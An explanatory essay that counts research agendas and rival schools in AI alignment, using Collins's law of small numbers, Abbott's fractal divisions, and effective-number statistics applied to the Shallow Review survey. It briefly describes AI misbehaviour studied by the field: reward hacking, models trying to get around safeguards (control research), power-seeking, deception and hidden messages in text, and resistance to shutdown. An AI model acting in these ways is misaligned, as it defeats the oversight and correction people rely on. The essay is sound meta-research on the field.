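# Counting camps in AI alignment: dozens of research agendas and a handful of rival schools

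## Agendas, schools and camps: what is being counted

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is part of a wider field, technical AI safety, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and looking for ways to get useful work out of untrusted models. The *Methodology* of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey, puts the number of research agendas in this wider field at about seventy for the year to November 2025.

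The sociologist Randall Collins studied the chains of teachers and pupils that connect philosophers across generations, and found between three and six rival schools in any period that produced new ideas. Seventy agendas is more than ten times that, but agendas and schools are for the most part different things, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

### The field and the people in it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the task more loosely as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. This is hard because engineers train a modern model rather than write it line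 by line, so they cannot look up in a design document what it will do in situations its training did not cover.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger a superhuman AI would pose to human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then gave engineers five problems to work on, including reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the intended job.

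More than a hundred people from thirteen countries contributed to the list of priorities that Casper and Mindermann drafted. The contributors' employers, which give a fair idea of who is involved now, include companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba), nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Palisade Research, universities such as Oxford and Tsinghua, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

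### Four units

A research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers or groups and has a shared method, a shared aim or shared leaders. One example is inoculation prompting, in which researchers instruct a model to misbehave mildly during training, because a model that picks up mild misbehaviour without being told to may become more inclined to bad behaviour in general. The boundaries between agendas are loose, and the same paper or person can appear under several. The survey's compilers also admit that their seventy entries vary greatly in coherence. Anthropic's Circuits work, which traces the computations inside a neural network, is a very coherent programme. "Iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting a model until its outputs improve, is enormous and has no leader, and the people who do it hardly think of it as an agenda.

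A school is a group that shares basic premises, argues against rivals and recruits successors to carry on its position. The Stoics are a clear example. According to *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (Collins, 2002), the Stoics, the Epicureans, the Aristotelians and Plato's Academy divided Greek philosophy among themselves for several centuries. They owned property, had a continuing income and kept their basic positions despite attacks from one another.

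This definition is demanding because it requires successors, and many people use the word "school" more freely. In *Sociology, Schools in*, the sociologist Edward Tiryakian separates a weak sense from a strong one. A weak school is any set of scholars with a similar outlook, whether or not they have ever met. A strong school has a central figure and students who extend that figure's principles, and its members cite one another and help recruits find grants and posts. The choice of sense affects the count. Pitirim Sorokin, whose study Tiryakian gives as the model of the weak sense, sorted the sociology of 1928 into nine schools, which is more than Collins's upper limit. Collins was counting lineages of teachers and pupils, so any comparison with his number has to use something close to the strong sense. Tiryakian also remarks that schools are common in the humanities and uncommon in the natural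 sciences, so it is quite possible that alignment, much of which is experimental, has fewer than three.

A camp is any group that people name as a side in a dispute, whether or not it meets the definition of a school. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark names two: people who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, safely, and people who do not want anyone to race towards it. A commenter replied that two incompatible strategies need not mean two groups, and saw only "a bunch of confused humans in a complex domain" who fall on different sides of one policy question and might change their minds. Anyone can name a camp, so the number of camps depends a good deal on who names them. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of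 factions, though in the public argument about AI rather than among researchers alone.

A cluster is a group of papers, people or beliefs that a statistical procedure produces. Typically, software converts each paper's abstract into a long list of numbers and groups the abstracts whose numbers are close. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety tried automated clustering, judged that the result "wasn't very good", and drew up its categories by hand. Even a good result would need interpretation, because two opponents who publish on the same technique will probably land in one cluster, while two allies who work on different techniques probably will not.

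### Why agendas combine and schools do not

Two agendas can both succeed, and one organization can use the results of both. OpenAI, for example, invests in both of the classes of training method that Pachocki describes. The first rewards a model for following a written specification while it learns to pursue goals, usually with another AI grading its actions. This works well in the average case but can fail in situations the grading never covered. The second builds on what the model absorbed from its initial training text, for instance by adding documents that encourage aligned behaviour. Its weakness is that heavy later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to compromise its principles to reach the goal. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning.

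According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the reason to combine methods in this way is that every safeguard would have to fail before an accident happened. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is one in ten, the same as with just one of them.

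Some agendas are harder to combine than others. Dung and Mai judge that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and adjusting a model's internal representations are largely compatible with each other and with how companies now build models. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, fits less well because it assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in one process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities before alignment training. Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, calls for a new architecture, and nobody yet knows whether it would fit with the rest. These are engineering obstacles, though, and somebody could test a combination by trying to build it.

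Other disagreements are contradictions between premises. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that inference. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that researchers can test their methods only on AI that is not yet able to kill them, but the methods must then work on AI that is. They compare this to testing whether your co-worker Bob would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of your town. His good conduct while the townspeople can still overrule him is poor evidence of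 what he would do with an army.

The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to much stronger ones well enough for everyone's life to depend on them. A commenter on *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* argues that gradual progress doesn't settle this, because even if AI moves smoothly from harmless to lethal, people still have to generalize from the one condition to the other. The two sides cannot both be right, but both could be partly wrong if the lessons carry over for some methods and fail for others.

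Premises of this kind also affect how people interpret the same event. OpenAI recalls that people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as either a setback or a chance to learn, depending on the sort of progress they expected. Organizations make poor stand-ins for schools because a single organization can change its premises. OpenAI initially held back its GPT-2 model under its old premise and now releases models step by step under its new one.

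Agendas are usually compatible, but a difference in premises can sometimes set them against each other too. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three concepts of alignment and argue that a realistic measure can promote alignment under one of them while doing active harm under another. They attribute this to the different threats researchers have in mind and to different views of what is desirable.

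### Ten projects, two schools

In a hypothetical example, a foundation funds ten projects. Some of the researchers, the "testers", believe that what people learn from today's models carries over to far more capable ones. The others, the "provers", believe that it doesn't, and that nobody should build a far more capable system without a proven theory of how it will behave. Each group writes against the other and trains students who continue the argument.

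Testers run six of the ten projects. They collect better human ratings, filter training data, stage debates between models, monitor written reasoning, build lie detectors, and attack finished models to find weak points. Provers run three, on the mathematics of goals, formal guarantees, and how a system could rewrite itself without changing its aims. The tenth project builds an instrument for reading the internal states of a neural network, and employs both testers and provers. They share an office and write papers together, but the testers want to use the instrument to repair the next model, while the provers want it for their theory and think the repairs are a distraction.

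If each project counts as an agenda, the foundation has ten agendas and two schools. The tenth project does not add a third school. It is not a compromise between the two either, because nobody on it has given up a premise. The results do not divide between the schools as the people do. Even if the testers turn out to be right, the provers' theorems will still be true, and the testers may well use them.

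The survey entries *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time* (2025) describe quite different techniques. Inoculation works through instructions during training, while the steering methods in the other entry change a model's internal signals without altering the trained network. Yet the survey's compilers list the same long set of assumptions for both, including that things are "generally smooth", that alignment is easier to achieve than the relevant capabilities, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. The researchers concerned might not accept every assumption on the compilers' list, but if one that both techniques need is false, that would undermine both agendas.

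The compilers also tag agendas with the problems that each might help to solve, using a list they describe as "one particular view of the field". *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification. People who work on the same problem do not necessarily belong to the same school, but the overlap does mean that the seventy entries represent fewer than seventy separate opinions about what is wrong.

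The mixed tenth project also has a rough counterpart in the research priorities that Casper and Mindermann drafted, which Tegmark and AI company employees both worked on despite the dispute over racing to superintelligence. Tegmark reports offering the 2025 statement against racing to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, none of whom signed. He sat on the steering committee for the priorities, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to them. The employees did so as individuals, so we can't tell from their employers which camp they would choose.

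### Who needs the count

Researchers can often move from one agenda to another by learning new tools, but moving between schools means giving up a premise. Newcomers choosing a project therefore benefit from finding out early which premise it depends on.

A funder who divides money among ten agendas may have placed only one bet if a single false assumption would make all ten fail. Dung and Mai suggest that funds and effort should often go to techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even when they are less reliable on their own.

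The number of agendas is nearly useless to an outsider judging how far the field agrees, because seventy teams with the same outlook could produce a list just as long.

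## Why one theory expects only three to six schools

Randall Collins set out his theory in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), which follows philosophers through ancient Greece, China, India, Japan, the Islamic world and Europe. He wanted to explain why some thinkers become famous while others, whose ideas may be just as good, are forgotten. He argues that philosophers compete for one another's scarce attention in what he calls the attention space, and he found that it has room for only a few positions at a time. His law of small numbers states that in an active intellectual community, three to six schools reproduce themselves for more than one or two generations.

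### From one position to six

When there is only one position, scholars have nothing to argue about. Collins associates such periods with stagnation, in which scholars preserve an old orthodoxy. People notice a new idea largely because it contradicts something, so a creative thinker needs an opponent, and the great philosophers tend to appear at least in pairs. Two opponents create an opening for a third party, who can mediate between them or reject them both. At the hypothetical foundation in the previous section, for example, a newcomer could tell the testers and provers that neither tests nor proofs will matter while companies race to build the most capable AI. The newcomer would probably find listeners among people tired of the quarrel.

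A fourth and a fifth position can form in the same way, but each makes it harder for the others to recruit. As Lundberg (2014) reconstructs the reasoning in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, a school needs allies and pupils to carry its ideas to the next generation. Up to six schools can each find followers and remain distinct from their rivals, but with more than six, some can't attract new pupils and eventually die out. Crowding may also prompt a sceptic to attack all the positions at once, or a synthesizer to combine several into one system.

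According to Collins, thinkers who win attention gain confidence and work harder, while those whom nobody notices lose heart and do less. He calls this drive emotional energy. Most scholars eventually give up on founding a position of their own and instead comment on someone else's theory or apply it to a narrow subject. Collins gives the example of a scholar who stops trying to rival Michel Foucault and becomes an expert on him. Hundreds of people can therefore do useful work within a handful of positions.

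Arthur Schopenhauer had excellent connections. He had studied under J. G. Fichte, one of the leading German Idealists, and had sponsors in Goethe's circle. Yet his lectures in Berlin in 1820 failed, just as Hegel was becoming the most celebrated Idealist. Schopenhauer argued that the will is the reality behind appearances, and his contemporaries took this for another variation on Fichte. In Collins's account, the Idealists had already filled all the places. Schopenhauer persisted, and he got one of the new places that opened in the 1850s and 1860s, after philosophers had turned against Hegel. Wagner and Nietzsche were among his followers. His main ideas had been in print for decades by then, but the competition had changed.

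### Splitting in success, uniting in decline

Philosophers also need an income. In Collins's theory, wars, reforms and new religions rarely change philosophical ideas directly, but they change which monasteries, courts, universities and publishers can support philosophers. Collins's rule is that "strong positions split, weak positions unite". A group whose institutions are growing has openings for many ambitious people, who start to disagree because they cannot all become famous for the same position. When a group is losing its institutions, old rivals have a reason to pool what they have left.

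The Idealists led the reform that turned German universities into research institutions, and soon split into followers of Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others. Sartre, Merleau-Ponty and Camus fell out soon after their circle came to dominate French intellectual life at the end of the Second World War. An example Collins gives from the losing side is Francisco Suárez, who combined the doctrines of the Thomists and the Scotists in the early seventeenth century. The two schools had been bitter rivals for centuries, but by then Bacon, Descartes and other newcomers were displacing both.

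The rule fits the law because mergers make room for new schools. If there are five schools and the four declining ones merge, the rising one can split into four and the total will still be five. Since rising groups can split, a quarrel among allies is poor evidence that their movement is failing.

Opponents may be closer to each other than they look. In the 1930s, the followers of Rudolf Carnap and those of Martin Heidegger each thought the other's kind of philosophy meaningless, yet both men had studied under the neo-Kantian Heinrich Rickert. Sorting philosophers by their teachers would have put Carnap and Heidegger in the same group.

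### What Collins counted

The range of three to six covers only schools that last. A generation in Collins's book is about 33 years, roughly a thinker's productive life, so a school must last more than 33 years on a lenient reading of the law and more than 66 on a strict one.

Collins also judged importance in hindsight, by the number of pages that histories of philosophy give to each thinker. His data cover about 2,700 philosophers, about 135 of them major. For Europe between 1600 and 1900 (nine generations), Lundberg reports 19 major philosophers, 61 secondary ones and 350 minor ones, or about 48 people per generation, two of them major. The law would allow at most six lasting schools among those 48 people, and the count leaves out philosophers who didn't get into the histories.

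According to Lundberg, the eight most prominent philosophers in ancient Greece had an average of four known disciples each, while the 237 minor ones averaged 0.4. We would expect this from Collins's theory, although historians may just have kept better records of famous philosophers' pupils.

So neither dozens of short-lived projects nor the roughly seventy research agendas in surveys of technical AI safety contradict the law. Collins's count excludes a project that ends after three years. Even if every agenda stood for a separate position, which is unlikely, the law would apply only to the number of positions that still had successors in the second half of this century.

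Alignment is also too young for the test. It is ten years old if it began with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and about 26 if it began with Yudkowsky's first writings around 2000. Either way, it has not yet completed one of Collins's generations. Collins ended his own history of philosophy at about 1935 because he thought only later thinkers could judge the importance of his own generation and the one before it. If alignment began around 2000, the lenient version of the test becomes possible in about 2033 and the strict version in about 2066, or 2082 if the field began in 2016. Alignment's rival positions today are therefore contenders, and a young field can have many of those. Collins has made the same point about markets, which can hold many more competitors for a few years, as the personal computer market did in the 1980s.

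### Which fields the law covers

The New York Review of Books said Collins's theory was supposed to apply to all intellectual disciplines. Collins made a somewhat narrower claim in 2002, that the law still matters in philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities. He left aside how, and how far, modern natural scientists have reached agreement.

He calls modern natural science "rapid-discovery science." Scientists settle one controversy quickly and build the next round of discoveries on the result, so the losing side usually does better to move on than to train pupils to continue the argument. Rival positions exist while a question is open, but scientists have little reason to maintain them for generations.

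Experiments seem able to settle only some disputes in alignment. An experiment can show whether a training technique makes an existing model less deceptive, but it cannot settle whether such results hold for much stronger AI. The law should therefore apply better to disputes about premises than to the choice of techniques.

Collins mentions that disputes over who discovered something first could help tell the two conditions apart. These disputes occur in fields where people already agree on what a discovery is, such as mathematics and the natural sciences. They are much rarer in philosophy, where people are more likely to say that their rivals are wrong. If alignment researchers came to quarrel mainly about credit, that would suggest the law does not apply very well to their field.

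Specialization makes schools harder to count because Collins treats every discipline and specialty as a separate attention space with its own small number of positions. Dividing a field into specialties can reduce conflict by creating more positions. In one of his examples, James Watson's molecular biologists declared traditional field biology outdated and tried to reform Harvard's biology department accordingly, and the traditionalists responded by developing the new subdiscipline of ecology.

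The blog post *Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All* (2007) uses this idea to extend the law to the natural sciences. It describes science as many small contests, each around a specific problem, though from a distance science looks like thousands of groups working on one vast frontier.

If alignment has seven specialties, with three to six positions in each, the law allows between 21 and 42 positions. With twelve specialties it allows as many as 72, enough for every agenda on the surveys' lists to count as a separate position. A defender of the law who counts too many positions can always identify more specialties, and then no result could refute the law.

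The same blogger had called the law "a useful, testable idea" six days earlier, in *The Law of Small Numbers* (2007). It is testable only if the boundaries of each specialty are drawn before the schools are counted. Collins writes that insiders tend to find an outsider's work uninteresting or out of focus because it doesn't answer the questions they argue about. One could therefore draw the boundaries from who reviews, cites and answers whom, then count the lasting positions within each. Ten rival schools that each recruited successors for two generations within one boundary would refute the upper limit, and a long creative period under a single school would refute the lower one.

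The figures of 21 and 42 also count positions, and a school can hold a position in more than one specialty. If the same three schools opposed each other in all seven specialties, there would be 21 positions but only three schools.

### How firm is the upper limit?

The upper limit is the weakest part of the theory. *The Law of Small Numbers* calls the law one of the "least explained points" in Collins's book. Its author more or less understands why there should be at least three positions, but can only guess at the reason for the maximum. Perhaps people cannot keep track of more than about six to eight positions opposed to their own, and treat any others as variations on the better-known ones. This would fit Schopenhauer's experience in Berlin, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be six. Collins has written both "three to six" and "rarely as many as six", which might simply describe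 a pattern in the data.

The argument from recruitment does not yield a definite number either. A field with ten times as many students might support more schools. Collins would presumably reply that extra students don't give anyone more hours to follow rival arguments. That is reasonable, but it only explains why there should be some limit.

Lundberg objects that Collins infers the psychology behind the law and never observes it. The theory requires philosophers to seek emotional energy in encounters with each other, yet the book contains no close study of letters, diaries or conferences that might show them doing so. Collins blames a lack of sources, but elsewhere in the book he notes that such documents are plentiful from the eighteenth century onwards. Lundberg adds that other sociologists can explain competition among philosophers equally well. Karl Mannheim, for instance, saw thinkers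 as representatives of social groups that fight over the official interpretation of reality. This is a good objection to Collins's explanation, but it weakens his count less, because a general struggle for power doesn't imply a limit of six.

Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, sees a different problem with the count, which is that Collins relies mainly on twentieth-century histories of philosophy by professional philosophers. These philosophers often look for distinguished predecessors to justify their own work, and they may project their own categories onto the past. Fuller thinks Collins accepts their accounts too readily. If historians leave out the schools that lost, or treat them as branches of the schools that won, they will report a small number even for periods in which contemporaries saw ten rivals. Textbook writers also have a practical reason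 to include few schools, since students have to remember them.

Collins did include more than 2,000 minor philosophers, so the losers are not entirely missing. But their low rank comes from the same histories, and a history written in 1840 would probably have given Schopenhauer very little space. Researchers who study alignment can avoid some of this bias by listing the contenders now, before anyone knows which will last.

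By Collins's figures, natural scientists produce more than a million publications a year, and social scientists and humanities scholars each produce about a tenth as many. He thinks the growth of higher education since the 1950s has created so many schools and sub-schools that philosophers no longer have a central argument, and that their work has become less creative as a result.

This diagnosis makes the law less useful for predicting the number of schools. More than one of Collins's generations passed between the early 1950s and 1998, and by his own account the surplus remained. He may still be right that most of these schools will eventually die out, but the upper limit looks more like a condition for productive argument than a cap on how many groups can exist. Alignment could likewise stay crowded for decades, with each group arguing mostly among its own members.

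### Divisions that repeat at every scale

In *Chaos of Disciplines*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott gives another reason to distrust a single number. He argues that opposing schools of thought resemble each other because each contains a smaller version of the same opposition. He compares these divisions to fractals, shapes that look alike at every scale. In a fern, for example, each frond is a small copy of the whole plant.

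*Methods of Discovery* (Abbott, 2004) uses the example of the dispute between positivists, who like to study society through surveys, and interpretivists, who prefer ethnography, or living among the people they study. Some survey researchers worry about how respondents understand each question, while others trust the errors to cancel out. Ethnographers divide in much the same way. Some index their field notes and develop hypotheses from the patterns, while others want to consider how particular words are used in particular sentences. Applying the same distinction again within each camp produces four groups. Abbott remarks that the survey researchers who trust the errors to cancel out have, in some ways, more in common with the ethnographers who index their notes than with colleagues who worry about meaning.

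The testers and provers could divide like this too. Some testers would want a theory of why their tests work, and some provers would want to try their theorems on real models. A theoretical tester and an experimental prover might work together happily even if they disagreed about whether anyone should build the next model.

If every group splits in two each round, six rounds produce 64 groups. Real disputes are never this regular, but repeated splitting could turn one disagreement into a list of groups almost as long as the surveys' list of agendas. Someone who stopped after the first round would report two camps, or four after the second.

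People's labels for themselves are not much help, because a label's meaning depends on who is being compared. Abbott (2016), in *Después de Chaos*, notes that when a social scientist claims to be a positivist, colleagues still have to find out what that means in relation to their own work. Similarly, an alignment researcher might seem like a pessimist inside an AI company and an optimist outside it.

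Abbott distinguishes this pattern from ordinary specialization. When biologists divide into ecologists and geneticists, they are all still doing biology. In a fractal division, the winners of a dispute often take over the losers' concerns and then divide along the old line. Conflict theorists defeated consensus theorists in American sociology in the 1970s. They then faced economists who regarded social institutions as a mirage produced by individual behaviour in markets, so they had to defend the idea of social stability, which had been their old opponents' subject. The disagreement continued with one fewer school. If schools in alignment consolidated in a similar way, the question that had divided them might still be unsettled.

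Collins and Abbott also disagree about how money affects a field. Collins expects a movement with growing support to split into rivals. Abbott thinks a field with plentiful resources can divide into specialties, and that the cycle of conflict and takeover is more likely when resources are short. Both could be right about different parts of a field, since a well-funded movement might produce new specialties and new rivalries at once.

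It is hard to say what would refute Abbott's scheme. In *The Blob* (2006), a discussion of the book on a seminar's blog, one reader asks whether the fractals are just ordinary dichotomies under a new name, and whether Abbott discovered the pattern or imposed it. The reader notes that Abbott himself asks in his epilogue whether he imposed it, but leaves the question for another book. The objection is fair, since a determined reader can split almost anything in two. Abbott's argument is more useful as a warning to state the level at which one is counting than as a prediction of the number of groups.

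### What the law would predict for alignment

Collins developed his law from the history of philosophy, and applying it to alignment is an inference. If alignment is a single attention space and its main disputes stay open, three to six schools should have second-generation successors by the 2060s or 2080s, depending on the starting date. By then, most of today's agendas would have ended, become ordinary engineering, or turned into tools that several schools use. The number of researchers and papers could keep growing, because most newcomers would join an existing position.

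The rule about splitting and uniting can be checked sooner. While money and jobs are increasing, new divisions should appear among former allies. Students of the best-known researchers are the most likely to break away, since Collins finds that pupils of important teachers have the most to gain by doing so. If funding collapsed, old opponents should start to combine. A merger between rival schools during a boom would count against the rule.

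Separate funding should also keep rival schools apart, as it did in ancient Greece. Collins also cites the late Middle Ages, when Thomists, Scotists and nominalists each controlled their own universities and kept opponents out of the professorships. Alignment schools with their own laboratories or donors should be similarly stubborn, while people who share an employer should argue more politely. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because it changed its mind about sudden progress even though it did not lack money. But OpenAI is a company, not a school, and the new premise suited its business of selling access to its models.

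All of this assumes that the disputes stay open. If researchers found a safe way to test whether lessons from weak AI systems carry over to much stronger ones, they might settle that argument as natural scientists do, and fewer than three schools might last. To tell whether they had reached agreement through evidence or fallen into the kind of orthodoxy that Collins associates with stagnation, one would have to check whether they were still making discoveries.

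## Agenda surveys: how the list reaches dozens

The figure of about seventy research agendas comes from an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has 74 entries, which cover 772 papers, posts and other outputs. Another team could have sorted the same material into forty entries or a hundred without anyone in the field changing their views.

### How the compilers filled the list

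The compilers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. They added every post on the Alignment Forum and every post about AI on LessWrong, two discussion sites where many alignment researchers publish informally. They also went through a year of Twitter, several conference pages and other people's collections of links. This gave them more than 3,000 links, of which they kept about 800. (Their notes on method also give a second pair of figures, more than 2,000 links and about 700 kept, and don't explain the difference.)

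A language model made the first selection and assigned links to agendas. It missed things systematically, so the compilers told it to discard less and sorted what remained by hand. They spent about two hours on each entry, or roughly 150 hours for all 74, and they admit that they specialize in almost none of the work. Ten friends in AI safety read a draft of about eighty pages. The compilers then asked fifty technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best. This is a decent way to catch a bad description of a specialty but less likely to catch an unnecessary entry, because a specialist who reads one entry may not notice that it overlaps with others.

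The survey covers technical work meant to prevent large unintended harms from future AI systems. It leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, legislation, and most work on limiting how capable AI becomes. The compilers used only public information and concede that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper about.

These limits are sensible for a survey of research, but they make it a poor place to look for camps. One of the two sides Tegmark named is people who don't want anyone to race towards superintelligence. If they work mostly on campaigning and policy, the survey would barely include them, however many there are.

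### What counts as one agenda

A shared method, aim or set of leaders is enough to make an agenda, so the entries differ in kind. Sparse coding is a method that splits a neural network's internal activity into separate, recognizable concepts. "Harm reduction for open weights" is defined by its aim of stopping people from removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download. The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is mostly the work of Vanessa Kosoy and a couple of colleagues.

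Some entries collect work that doesn't fit elsewhere. "Other interpretability", "Other evals", "Other corrigibility" and "Various Redteams" contain 105 outputs, about one in seven. (Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weak points.) The compilers describe their whole section on model psychology as a set of things people happen to be doing.

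They also say that this edition relies less on charismatic leaders and more on types of solution than earlier editions did. This probably makes it easier to look things up, but it makes the list less like a list of schools in Tiryakian's strong sense, which have a central figure.

A separate section on companies lists 54 outputs, many of which also appear under the agendas. OpenAI has 13 of the 54, although the compilers say it has no public alignment agenda.

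The compilers started from the previous year's categories, divided the entries among themselves, and made many local changes, especially splits and mergers. "Pragmatic interpretability" means solving concrete safety problems with fairly simple tools for looking inside a model, without trying to work out everything the model does. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists ten people and estimates that 30 to 60 work on it full time. The entry for "Other interpretability" has the same ten names and the same estimate. Somebody seems to have split one entry in two and copied the details across, which would have raised the number of agendas by one.

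The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety arranges its entries in a tree and lists 772 outputs under them, but the number of separate works is smaller because a paper can appear under several entries. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for instance, appears under character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training). Four of the six outputs under "Debate" appear again in an entry on using existing models to align new ones, which is under a different top-level heading.

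The compilers tried to make the list less arbitrary. Besides the automated clustering mentioned earlier, they asked an AI to revise the categories starting from the papers, but neither method gave very good results. Agendas may have no sharp boundaries for software to find, or the tools may have been too crude, since the compilers had not yet tried some of the more specialized methods.

### Invented titles

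After the survey came out, a reader from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked ideas in alignment, complained about the entry on its work. The entry listed three outputs under titles that did not exist, though the links led to real papers by the company. It also cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which the reader could not find anywhere and whose web address was plainly a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique. The compilers say they wrote the review themselves, gave language models only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

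The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has since corrected its entry for *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, which now lists the three real papers and no critique. The correction left the count at three, so invented titles don't necessarily distort the totals. But the people who noticed the problem were the ones whose work the entry described, and a reader could not tell how many other entries had the same problem.

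Smaller errors remain. One paper on inoculation prompting appears correctly under Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry but under Said Boulite and colleagues in another. The entries on capability evaluations and "Various Redteams" each list two titles twice and include a funder's call for applications among the research outputs.

### Adjusting for size

A plain count treats "Various Redteams", with 57 outputs, as the equal of Scientist AI, with two. The effective number corrects for this. It is the square of the total number of outputs, divided by the sum of the squares of each entry's outputs:

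effective number = (sum of outputs)² ÷ (sum of squared outputs)

If two agendas have 50 papers each, the result is 100² ÷ (50² + 50²), or 2. If one has 90 papers and the other 10, the result is 10,000 ÷ 8,200, or about 1.2, because the field is close to having a single agenda. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament where a few large ones hold most of the seats.

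The survey's 772 outputs are spread across 74 entries, but they are as concentrated as they would be in about 42 agendas of equal size. This effective number is the square of the total number of outputs (595,984) divided by the sum of the entries' squared outputs (14,242). The five largest entries, "Various Redteams", sparse coding, capability evaluations, reverse engineering and control, together hold about a quarter of the outputs.

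| Top-level heading | Entries | Outputs | Effective number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 17.8 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 8.9 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 6.1 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8.1 |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | 5.8 |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 4.3 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Whole survey | 74 | 772 | 41.8 |

Black-box work shapes or monitors a model's behaviour, mostly without looking inside, while white-box work examines the model's internals. "Multi-agent first" covers how multiple AI systems interact with each other and how AI interacts with society. "Make AI solve it" uses AI systems to supervise or explain other AI systems, and "safety by construction" aims for designs with some built-in assurance.

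The errors have little effect on the figure of 42, since removing the four repeated titles from the two large entries raises it only to 42.5. The way the compilers divided the work has a larger effect. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists nearly a third of all the evaluation outputs under "Various Redteams". Splitting that entry into three equal parts would raise the effective number for the whole survey to about 49, while merging the six entries on iterative alignment instead would lower it to about 38.

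The number of outputs is also a poor measure of how many people work on an agenda. Arb estimates that more than a hundred people work full time on safeguards, the filters and monitors that surround a finished model, and between one and five on brain-like AI safety, which tries to learn from the brain circuits behind human social instincts. Yet both entries have six outputs. Company engineers may have little time or permission to publish, while an independent researcher can put out several blog posts a year.

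One can apply the same formula to Arb's staff estimates, using the middle of each range, or the minimum where Arb gives only a minimum. This excludes five entries that have no estimate. Arb gives a single figure of more than 500 people for the six iterative alignment entries combined. The effective number of agendas is about 39 if those people are spread evenly over the six entries, or about 17 if iterative alignment counts as one agenda.

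These staff figures are very rough, and many people are probably counted in more than one of them. But they show that the decision to count iterative alignment as one agenda or six, which no formula can make, matters more here than all the other inequalities in size.

### Why the seven headings are not seven schools

The formula gives an effective number of 4.5 for the seven top-level headings. This is in the middle of Collins's range of three to six, but it is not evidence for his law.

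With seven headings, the effective number had to be between one and seven, so a result in Collins's range was quite likely from the start. The result also depends on how the compilers chose the headings. They gave evaluations a separate heading because there were so many of them, but most evaluations study a model from the outside and could reasonably have gone under black-box safety. That would have lowered the effective number to 2.8, just below Collins's minimum, without any researcher changing position.

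The headings also group agendas with nearly opposite premises. In the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* includes both iterative alignment and control. Control researchers assume that an early powerful AI is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safeguards, and they look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. The case for iterative alignment, as Arb states it, assumes that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. The two agendas share a heading because both deal mainly with behaviour.

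Collins's schools also define themselves against their opponents, so seventy rival positions should produce a lot of criticism. The compilers searched citations and links for critiques of the agendas and found technical critiques "somewhat rare", though they suspect that they missed many. Sparse coding has several critics, including a Google DeepMind team that had worked on the method, reported negative results and gave it a lower priority. That team behaved more like Collins's natural scientists than like a school defending its doctrine.

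### Sorting the agendas by premise

The compilers also gave many agendas labels that come closer to premises. One set of labels comes from a grid by the researcher Richard Ngo, which classifies research by type and degree of optimism. Arb Research explains that engineering means repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs, behavioural research studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive research studies the algorithms inside the model. The compilers call the grid "3x3", but they also use a fourth type, mathematics and philosophy, which supplies concepts for the other three.

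The degree of optimism, which they call the target case, is how hard alignment turns out to be in the situations where the agenda is supposed to help. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing, and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. (In the entries themselves, this seems to be labelled the "average case".) In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, can deceive people without any practice, and hide messages in ordinary text. The pessimistic case covers everything between these two.

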